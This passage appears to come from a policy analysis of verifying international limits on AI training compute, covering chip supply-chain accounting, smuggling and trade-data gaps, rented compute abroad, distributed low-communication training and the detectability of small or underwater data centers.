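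An evader can make a data center look like an ordinary building but can't secretly replace this supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A monitor with access to these companies' production and sales records would therefore know about most of the world's AI chips, including those in buildings the monitor couldn't identify from satellite images.

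### From the factory to the server hall

Suppose the chip is an Nvidia B200, which sold widely in 2025 and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e). Its first record is an order for wafers, the silicon disks on which TSMC makes the logic. The memory maker records a delivery of memory stacks. TSMC's packaging plant then joins the logic and memory into a finished chip that can be counted.

Nvidia delivers a chip to a server manufacturer and books the revenue. The manufacturer builds the chip into a server and ships it. If the server crosses a border, the exporter and the importer each file a customs declaration. The buyer records the purchase as capital spending, and weeks or months later the chip starts adding to a data center's electricity bill.

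Outsiders see most of these records only in summary. Chip companies don't consistently publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, typical prices and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Nvidia reports its revenue by the customer's billing location, as TrendForce notes, and doesn't have to say where the chips went. Customs codes alone don't help much because, according to Tom's Hardware, they don't separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

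Chip production can also be estimated from component supplies. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a method for calculating the wafers, packaging and memory needed for the estimated chip sales and comparing them with estimates of suppliers' output. A chip designer that secretly made 10% more chips than it declared would need about 10% more of each component from suppliers, which keep their own records.

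### What is left after subtraction

The accounting takes one line:

unexplained chips = production − chips traced to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that 20.2 million chips had been produced by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 14.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world total. This unit measures computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips. Epoch AI also attributes about 0.85 million H100e to the cloud company CoreWeave and 0.55 million to xAI, which brings the total for the seven companies to about 15.7 million.

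Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to everyone else, which according to Epoch AI includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Most of these owners have nothing to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of them but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If all of those chips were in one place, which is unlikely, they could reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold of the loosest proposed ban, in about a month.

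The 15.7 million chips described as traced were also matched to owners by estimate; nobody followed them from the factory. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%, because at the lower figure Meta would have been spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

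The correction is sensible, but two percentage points of Nvidia's sales in the first nine months of 2025 is roughly 130,000 H100e, more than the 100,000 needed for the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example.

### How much an error of 1% can hide

One percent of 20 million H100e is 200,000, which is about the capacity of Google's Omaha site and enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two weeks. An evader could break the strictest proposed ban with 1,000 chips, and the records would have to be accurate to one part in 20,000 to show that they were missing.

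Public estimates are far from accurate to within 1%. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. A mistake in the opposite direction could just as easily have left out a million H100e of real chips.

The delay between sale and operation adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a three-month delay. The other four million were still being shipped, stored or installed. The ownership figures also leave out $21 billion of inventory held by Nvidia. An owner who wanted to divert chips could claim for months that they were in a warehouse waiting for a building to be finished, and this would be plausible because many other owners would be storing chips for that reason.

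### From owner to address

Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips are, because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't include the countries in which the chips are located. A newer Epoch AI database uses customs records and domestic production to estimate national shares. It estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These estimates can help a monitor decide which country to search, but they don't identify the buildings that hold the chips.

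How much an owner's name reveals about where its chips are depends on the owner. xAI's chips are easy to locate because two well-known sites in the Memphis area hold nearly all the capacity it owns. Google's are harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about five million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, so 200,000 missing chips would be only 4% of them.

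Sales records become more useful when a monitor combines them with evidence from the sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is the cloud provider, had about 250,000. A monitor with satellite images and permits for that one site could therefore account for about half of the purchases, and would know from the sales estimate to ask Oracle about the other 250,000 or so.

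### Testing the records against smugglers

Smuggling into China is the best available test of this kind of accounting, because smugglers are trying to hide the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules twice since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock.

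Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e, were diverted or disappeared, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company.

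The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 were mostly of the newest type and equal to about 111,000 H100e. They may be in China or in a warehouse, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

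To estimate total chip smuggling from the known cases, the researchers guessed that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80% (a footnote gives 10 to 60%). Nobody has measured this rate for chips. The guess draws on the share of tax evasion and corporate fraud that investigators uncover.

The guess about the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the spread in Epoch AI's estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what such reports allege is accurate, which leaves 152,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of this route has a median of 530,000 and a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

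The second route starts in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for annual sales per dealer (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

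The final estimate combines the results of the two methods, which narrows the interval. This narrowing is not fully justified, because the methods share some evidence. Several cases appear in both, and some of the Supermicro servers may be the same ones that reporters saw on sale in China. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

Public records alone would have revealed very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with open data, searched Southeast Asian trade records for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. It also searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips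 the documents explicitly mention.

A government hiding chips for a forbidden training run would probably be harder to catch than these smugglers. Journalists found the dealers because dealers have to attract customers, and a military laboratory with its own shell companies doesn't need to advertise. But a treaty monitor might have legal access to company records that journalists don't have, at least in countries that cooperate.

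### Malaysia's missing exports

Customs data can expose diversion because every shipment should appear in two countries' records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case.

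The direction of the gap makes sense if the servers contained restricted chips. An importer in China has little reason to lie to Chinese customs about goods that are legal to sell there, while an exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to misdeclare them. In October 2026, Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Servers declared that way would not be counted in Malaysia's server exports.

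The mismatch could also have innocent explanations. Two countries' records of their trade with each other often differ, for example because only one counts goods in transit, and many of these servers may have contained no AI chips. Nor can the mismatch simply be added to Epoch AI's 660,000, since some chips may be in both figures. It is best used to decide where to investigate.

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". That claim was hard to reconcile with the indictments that followed and the gap in Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on November 8, 2026. Huang had admitted to a relationship with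 a Megaspeed executive whom the American government suspects of spying for China. Whatever the investigation finds, a monitor shouldn't have to rely on a seller's word about where its products went.

### Two counts of China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table compares this with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

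| Source of capacity | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and chips made in China | 1.36 million H100e | 1.12 million H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.66 million |
| Total inside China | 1.82 million | 1.78 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | Not counted |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals for chips inside China are almost equal, partly because two differences happen to offset each other. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is lower, but its estimate of domestic production is higher because it includes smaller Chinese chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out. The totals are also not independent, because ChinaTalk takes its numbers for legal imports and for Huawei from Epoch AI, and both smuggling estimates build on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security.

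A second ChinaTalk analyst provided a better check by working backward from the computing power needed to train China's AI models and serve their users. This analyst also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two compared results only after both had finished. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to both totals for chips inside China, but only about half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

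The records can show that China has far less computing power than the United States, but they are much too coarse to show whether 100,000 chips are missing. The supply estimate for smuggling alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e for 2025 when news of the Supermicro case broke, a change almost as large as the stock of chips in the worked example.

### Closer to counting plutonium than to hearing a test

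Chip accounting looks for a gap between two numbers, rather than recording an event as a seismometer does. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use the same method to keep track of nuclear material. They add a plant's deliveries to its opening stock, subtract what left the plant and the stock they find at the end of the period, and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

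Small percentage errors in large stocks are a problem for nuclear inspectors too. At a plant that separates eight tons of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Plutonium passes through such a plant as liquid and powder, so inspectors have to measure it, and their measurements are never exact. But chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a monitor with full access could count them one by one. Most of the error in today's chip estimates comes from lack of access.

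Koopmanschap and Barten write that such a system would have to follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and forbid any transfer outside the system by default. A factory that refused to take part would have to stop production. Hidden facilities could then contain only chips made before the agreement. The world's stock of chips grows so fast that the last two years of sales make up most of it, so tracking would soon cover most computing power, but it would not cover older chips that had already been hidden.

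The monitor would also have to account for chips that have failed or gone out of service. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI don't subtract these, which matters little for a world total. But under a treaty, an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere, so inspectors would have to see any chips reported as scrap being destroyed.

Accounting is also slow. Prosecutors say that $510 million of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May of 2025, and the indictment became public in 2026. At the case's average computing power per dollar, those servers hold about 29,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days. American officials knew something earlier, because they had put a hold on shipments to the front company. Even so, accounting was slower than the test-ban network, which issues its first list of events within about an hour.

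### Chips that China makes itself

A country with its own chip industry can add to its stock without leaving a record at Nvidia or foreign customs. ChinaTalk estimates that chips from Chinese designers account for 904,000 H100-equivalents, about 700,000 from Huawei and the rest from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. It could make this estimate because the companies publish reports and some are seeking investors. A government that wanted to keep its stock secret could tell them to stop publishing this information.

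For now, the supply chain limits how large this gap can become. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The memory makers' records would therefore give some indication of Huawei's output too. But on paper, 904,000 H100e is already several times what a large hidden run would need, though ChinaTalk cautions that no outsider has confirmed how well Huawei's chips and software perform.

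### When the chips stay where they are

Developers can get around chip accounting by renting chips, even when every record is accurate. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The engineers' company had earlier signed its lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter, the data center's owner asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reports. A perfect register of chips would have shown the correct owner and address throughout.

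AI developers also commonly rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of who uses computing power, *AI Chip Users*, because the lists of owners and users differ so much.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing capacity equivalent to about a million H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this the least certain part of its count. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

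According to ChinaTalk, this capacity probably isn't suitable for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the rented chips. A reader objected that the delay shouldn't matter much for training. That seems right, because the chips have to exchange data quickly with each other, and they are in the same building. The engineers with the hard drives avoided sending their data over the long connection.

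Rental also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In November 2026, researchers found signs that Chinese AI models had run on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Chips rented in a Malaysian data center could leave the same signs as smuggled chips in Beijing.

Until recently, American export rules generally allowed such rentals. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that on November 16, 2026, the United States issued new rules on remote access that require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. For chips already installed abroad, a monitor would need the cloud companies' customer records and would have to find out who owns the subsidiaries that sign the contracts. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what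 share of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would say.

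## Can a training run be spread over sites too small to notice?

An evader could spread 100,000 chips over many sites. If the 140-megawatt run from the earlier example were split among 14 sites, each would need about ten megawatts, near the smallest that satellite searches can reliably find. The chips would still have to train one model together, over connections much slower than the cables inside a data center.

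### Why the chips normally sit together

In an ordinary run, the chips combine their results after every step and wait for each other before starting the next. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they may do this several times per second. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up the whole cluster (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

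Each exchange is about as large as the model itself, because it contains a correction for every one of the model's numbers, or parameters. A trillion parameters at two bytes each make 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, each site needs a connection of this speed:

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, roughly 27,000 times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that it would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over such connections by the usual methods.

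### Large sites with their own cables

Companies with large sites can buy faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber. The model would be so large that neighboring sites would need connections of 6,000 terabits per second. Even so, exchanging data between sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Distance hardly matters, because a signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds, while each training step would take about five seconds.

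Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single data centers.

These companies spread out to find enough electricity, not to hide. The sites in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 to 800 megawatts each, so even the smallest would be twice the size of the data center in the example. The fiber would also need construction permits in several states.

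### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower connections have to communicate less. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, using its own share of the data. After 100 steps, for example, the sites calculate a shared correction:

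correction = average over all sites of (model before the 100 steps − model after them)

They use it to update the old shared model, carry over some momentum from earlier corrections, and start the next 100 steps from the result. Each site still has to send 2 terabytes, but it now has 1,000 seconds instead of ten, so the connection can be a hundred times slower, about 16 gigabits per second. The DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

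Later versions reduce the load further. Sites can exchange one part of the model at a time while their chips keep computing. They can also round off the corrections and send only the largest ones. The most heavily compressed large run so far shrank its corrections about 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers, or 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers assumed here. The same compression would cut each site's upload from 16 gigabits per second to about 220 megabits per second.

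### What the public runs have achieved

That run was Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described in March 2026 as the largest yet conducted over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants joined and left freely, with an average of 17 contributing at a time. Together they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and it beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Earlier models trained over the internet may be a more useful comparison. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7%, and a checkpoint of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

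Lidin and colleagues report that chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, alternating 20 minutes of work with 70 seconds of communication. They give the connection speeds as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which a good home connection could provide. These figures are inconsistent. At the stated compression, each participant's correction is about 2 gigabytes, and each of the 20 participants has to download the other 19 corrections. At 500 megabits per second that takes about ten minutes, which would lower the computing share to roughly two thirds. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. The run is good evidence that infrequent, compressed exchanges work, but weaker evidence that home internet is fast enough for them.

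Google's researchers compared quality in a more controlled way in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. They divided the chips into eight groups that didn't wait for each other and trained models of up to 9 billion parameters. This matched the results of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In one test, the average score on text tasks was 69.8, against 70.1 for the ordinary method. The ordinary method's own score varied by about as much when the researchers simulated hardware failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new method also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a network of 1 gigabit per second.

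### How far this is from the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is about half the limit in the strictest proposed ban, about 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP run in the example, and about 1/1,000 of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4.

The hardware was also modest. Seventeen participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, the minimum for taking part, would have about 340 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would draw about half a megawatt, and satellites would probably miss them even if they were all in one building. Nobody has publicly shown that dozens of ten-megawatt sites can train a frontier model this way.

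In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the training itself is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts internet runs will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips. That obstacle would constrain a government less, because it could buy the chips or take them from companies.

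Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because the chips that generate attempts at a task can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines or groups of machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much computation as the machines that updated it.

### What each extra site costs

When sites train copies of a model independently, the copies diverge. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill. Two copies may descend into parallel valleys with a hill between them, and averaging them can put the shared model on the hill, where it performs worse. This problem tends to grow with the number of copies.

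Epoch AI draws on a 2025 scaling study to estimate that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, so the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty is:

extra computation = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

For 10,000 sites this gives a factor of 6, which is Epoch AI's own extrapolation. For 14 sites it gives about 1.7, so the example run would take 49 days instead of 29. To finish in 29 days, the evader would need about 27 sites and roughly 190,000 H100s instead of 100,000, because each new site adds to the penalty as well as to the computing power.

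The true penalty could be much smaller. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the same scaling study found that the method works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary training. Google's eight groups showed no clear loss either, though a benchmark average might not reveal a 1.5-fold difference in computation. For a large model on 14 sites, a penalty factor between 1 and 1.7 seems reasonable.

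Very small sites do much worse. Their chips have too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient or split the model between sites, which requires more communication. Rahman estimates that training over connections of 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as training in one place. In his simulation of a 10^26 FLOP run on very small sites, the model is only as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even after he corrects for the drift between copies.

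Rahman still concludes that runs above every existing or proposed compute limit are possible on sites below every proposed reporting threshold. He is confident of the general finding but not of his exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. The experiments behind those figures used at most 16 copies and models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the simulation extrapolates their results to as many as 250 times more copies. He also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good training text.

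### The odds that every site stays hidden

Suppose each of the 14 sites has a 90% chance of escaping notice, and that finding one tells the monitor nothing about the others. The chance that all of them escape is:

0.9^14 = 0.23

The monitor would therefore find at least one site 77% of the time. The same arithmetic makes a whole series of nuclear tests harder for a state to hide than a single test. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of sites and the monitor's chance of finding each one.

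| Chance of finding each site | All 14 escape | All 27 escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 76% |
| 5% | 49% | 25% |
| 10% | 23% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.2% |

Nobody has measured the chance of finding a hidden ten-megawatt data center, so the 10% row is only an illustration. But a monitor doesn't need to be very good at finding any particular site. A method that misses nine out of ten sites would usually find at least one of the 14 that a run depends on.

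Dividing the run further adds sites but may make each one harder to find. At one megawatt per site, the example run would need at least 140 sites. To keep the chance that they all escape detection at 23%, the monitor's chance of finding each one would have to fall from 10% to about 1%. A fall that large is plausible for satellite searches, because a one-megawatt site looks like many ordinary buildings. It is less plausible for leaks by employees, because 140 sites need more people than 14.

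Finding one site may not stop the run, because some training methods still work when a site drops out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

### When one site gives away the others

The calculation assumes that the sites succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely for parts of one project. They would probably get their chips from some of the same suppliers, use the same engineers, and send data to each other.

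Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplier's records or an engineer who talks exposes every site at once. If this is added to the 10% risk of detection at each building, the chance that all 14 escape falls from 23% to 22%. If the 10% already includes it, the chance rises to about 45%, because the sites are then more likely to escape together or be caught together. Using the same design for every building can also help the evader, because if the monitor's software can't recognize that design, it may miss all 14.

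The 10% in the example is the chance that someone notices a building from its appearance or power use. Leaks and purchase records are additional risks, and they could easily exceed 5%. A 40% chance of exposure through people or paperwork would reduce the chance of staying hidden from 23% to 14%. Whether these risks outweigh the monitor's shared blind spots depends on how well it can use human sources and company records. The blind spots may matter more in a country where informants are rare and suppliers answer to the government.

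Once a monitor has found one site, the shared connections help the monitor. Rahman expects that inspecting a single site could produce evidence that exposes the rest. His precedent for short-notice visits is the American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, which took place 18 times a year under their last arms treaty.

He is also optimistic about whistleblowers, because people have to install and maintain every site, and any of them might report it. But he expects whistleblowers to be much less effective against a government than against a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups scattered chips with hidden data centers and suggests looking for both through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

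Although a distributed run depends on its network links, monitoring them may not help much in detecting it. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and compressed corrections don't take up an unusual amount of it. Rahman therefore rates traffic monitoring as very weak. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a limit on the data that can leave a group of chips, low enough to block training but high enough to send answers to customers. This could work at known data centers with inspectors, though the limit would have to be much stricter to block low-communication training than to block ordinary training. It wouldn't restrict a site that the inspectors don't know about.

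Spreading out a training run does not hide the chip purchases. In the example, 100,000 chips would be missing from the records whether they were in one building or 14, and any loss of efficiency would increase the number missing. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can act as one. They think monitors may have to include sites with about 5,000 chips, which would draw seven megawatts in the example.

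### Compared with muffling an explosion

A state that detonates a nuclear device in a large cavity also accepts a penalty in exchange for a weaker signal. A cavity in salt can weaken the seismic waves about 70-fold. Dividing a run among 14 sites reduces the power at each site only 14-fold, and total power stays the same or grows. A fully muffled one-kiloton test is well below what the international network can reliably detect, whereas a ten-megawatt site is still near the limit of what satellites can detect.

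The developer hiding a training run also has to avoid detection for much longer than a nuclear tester does. The tester has to hide a cavity beforehand and contain the gas afterward, but the seismic signal is over in minutes. All 14 data centers have to stay hidden during construction and throughout the run, which takes at least a month.

On the other hand, a state that wants to muffle a nuclear test has little experience to go on, because only a few nuclear explosions have tested the method and the state can't practice openly without breaking the ban. Companies and researchers are improving low-communication training in public, for commercial reasons, and they publish their methods. The penalties of training this way are therefore likely to shrink, while the rock around a cavity will muffle an explosion no better than it did in 1966.

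## What would an unseen training run cost the evader?

An evader can avoid building an enormous data center, the most conspicuous part of a secret run, by using fewer chips for longer. Ten thousand H100-equivalents (H100e) draw about 14 megawatts, near the smallest size that satellite searches reliably find. At 40% utilization, they would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, 289 days for 10^26 and 7.9 years for 10^27.

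The table adds other cluster sizes and an approximate price for a site built without concealment. The price is based on Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, which puts the cost of a Meta data center in Utah at $5.0 billion for 151,000 H100e, or about $33,000 per H100e.

| Cluster | Price if built openly | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | $33 million | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
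| 10,000 H100e | $330 million | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100e | $3.3 billion | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 500,000 H100e | $17 billion | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Electricity adds little to the evader's cost. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 97 gigawatt-hours on any of these clusters, which costs roughly $10 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How long an evader can wait

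In his study of distributed training, Rahman assumes that no run lasts longer than two years. In that time, 10,000 H100e could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would break the proposed bans at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP but not the two at 10^27 FLOP.

A two-year limit on a training run makes sense when developers are racing, because a run that takes eight years produces a model designed with eight-year-old methods. If a treaty stopped everyone else from advancing, an evader could take longer. But the chips might not last, since one commenter on covert projects estimates their working life at about five years. An evader who needed replacements would have to find them while inspectors tracked every new chip.

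Waiting also gives monitors more time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone discovers the site. The chance that it stays hidden is then:

0.98^(number of months)

This gives a run a 98% chance of staying undetected for 29 days, 83% for 289 days and 15% for 7.9 years. The 2% monthly risk is only an illustration. An evader who wants 10^26 FLOP can run 10,000 chips for 289 days or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The larger site is less likely to be detected during the run unless its monthly risk is at least about nine times as high. Construction reduces this advantage, because monitors can also find a site in the year or more before it starts operating, and a larger site is easier to spot.

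### A hundred thousand chips on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, is the most detailed public analysis of a large hidden site. It examines whether a state could train a model on the seabed using computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips.

Companies have already put small data centers underwater. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites. Its newest, near Shanghai, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, and part of it stands above the water.

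A site with 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times as much as the Natick capsule. Teague and colleagues consider this feasible because undersea cables routinely carry much more power and seawater is an excellent coolant. They assume 75 to 100 capsules of two megawatts each, spread over two to nine hectares, though nobody has verifiably operated a fully submerged capsule that powerful.

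Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day, or nearly 1,400 times in 29 days. Software can handle some of these interruptions, but others require a technician to unplug and reinsert a connector or clean dust off an optical fiber.

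Natick's engineers couldn't repair a failed server underwater, so they shifted its work to others and left it switched off until they raised the capsule. A state could install spare chips and duplicate connections, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays. The nitrogen that protected Natick's servers from corrosion would not prevent failures in the optical links, which may be the worst reliability problem in a large cluster.

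### What the sea hides

Once such a site is running, its heat would be hard to see. The warming at the surface is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

This gives a rise of 0.3°C for 200 megawatts, a slow current of 0.17 meters per second, a site 100 meters wide and mixing to a depth of ten meters. Sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins, and coastal currents are usually faster, which makes the rise smaller. A site in a still lake would be easier to find because it would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer. SatVu's sharp thermal camera helps little at sea because it doesn't record the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to measure absolute water temperature.

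Sound travels farther, and an underwater microphone might pick up the hum of transformers, which is at twice the frequency of the grid, from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so a monitor who heard the sound would still need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

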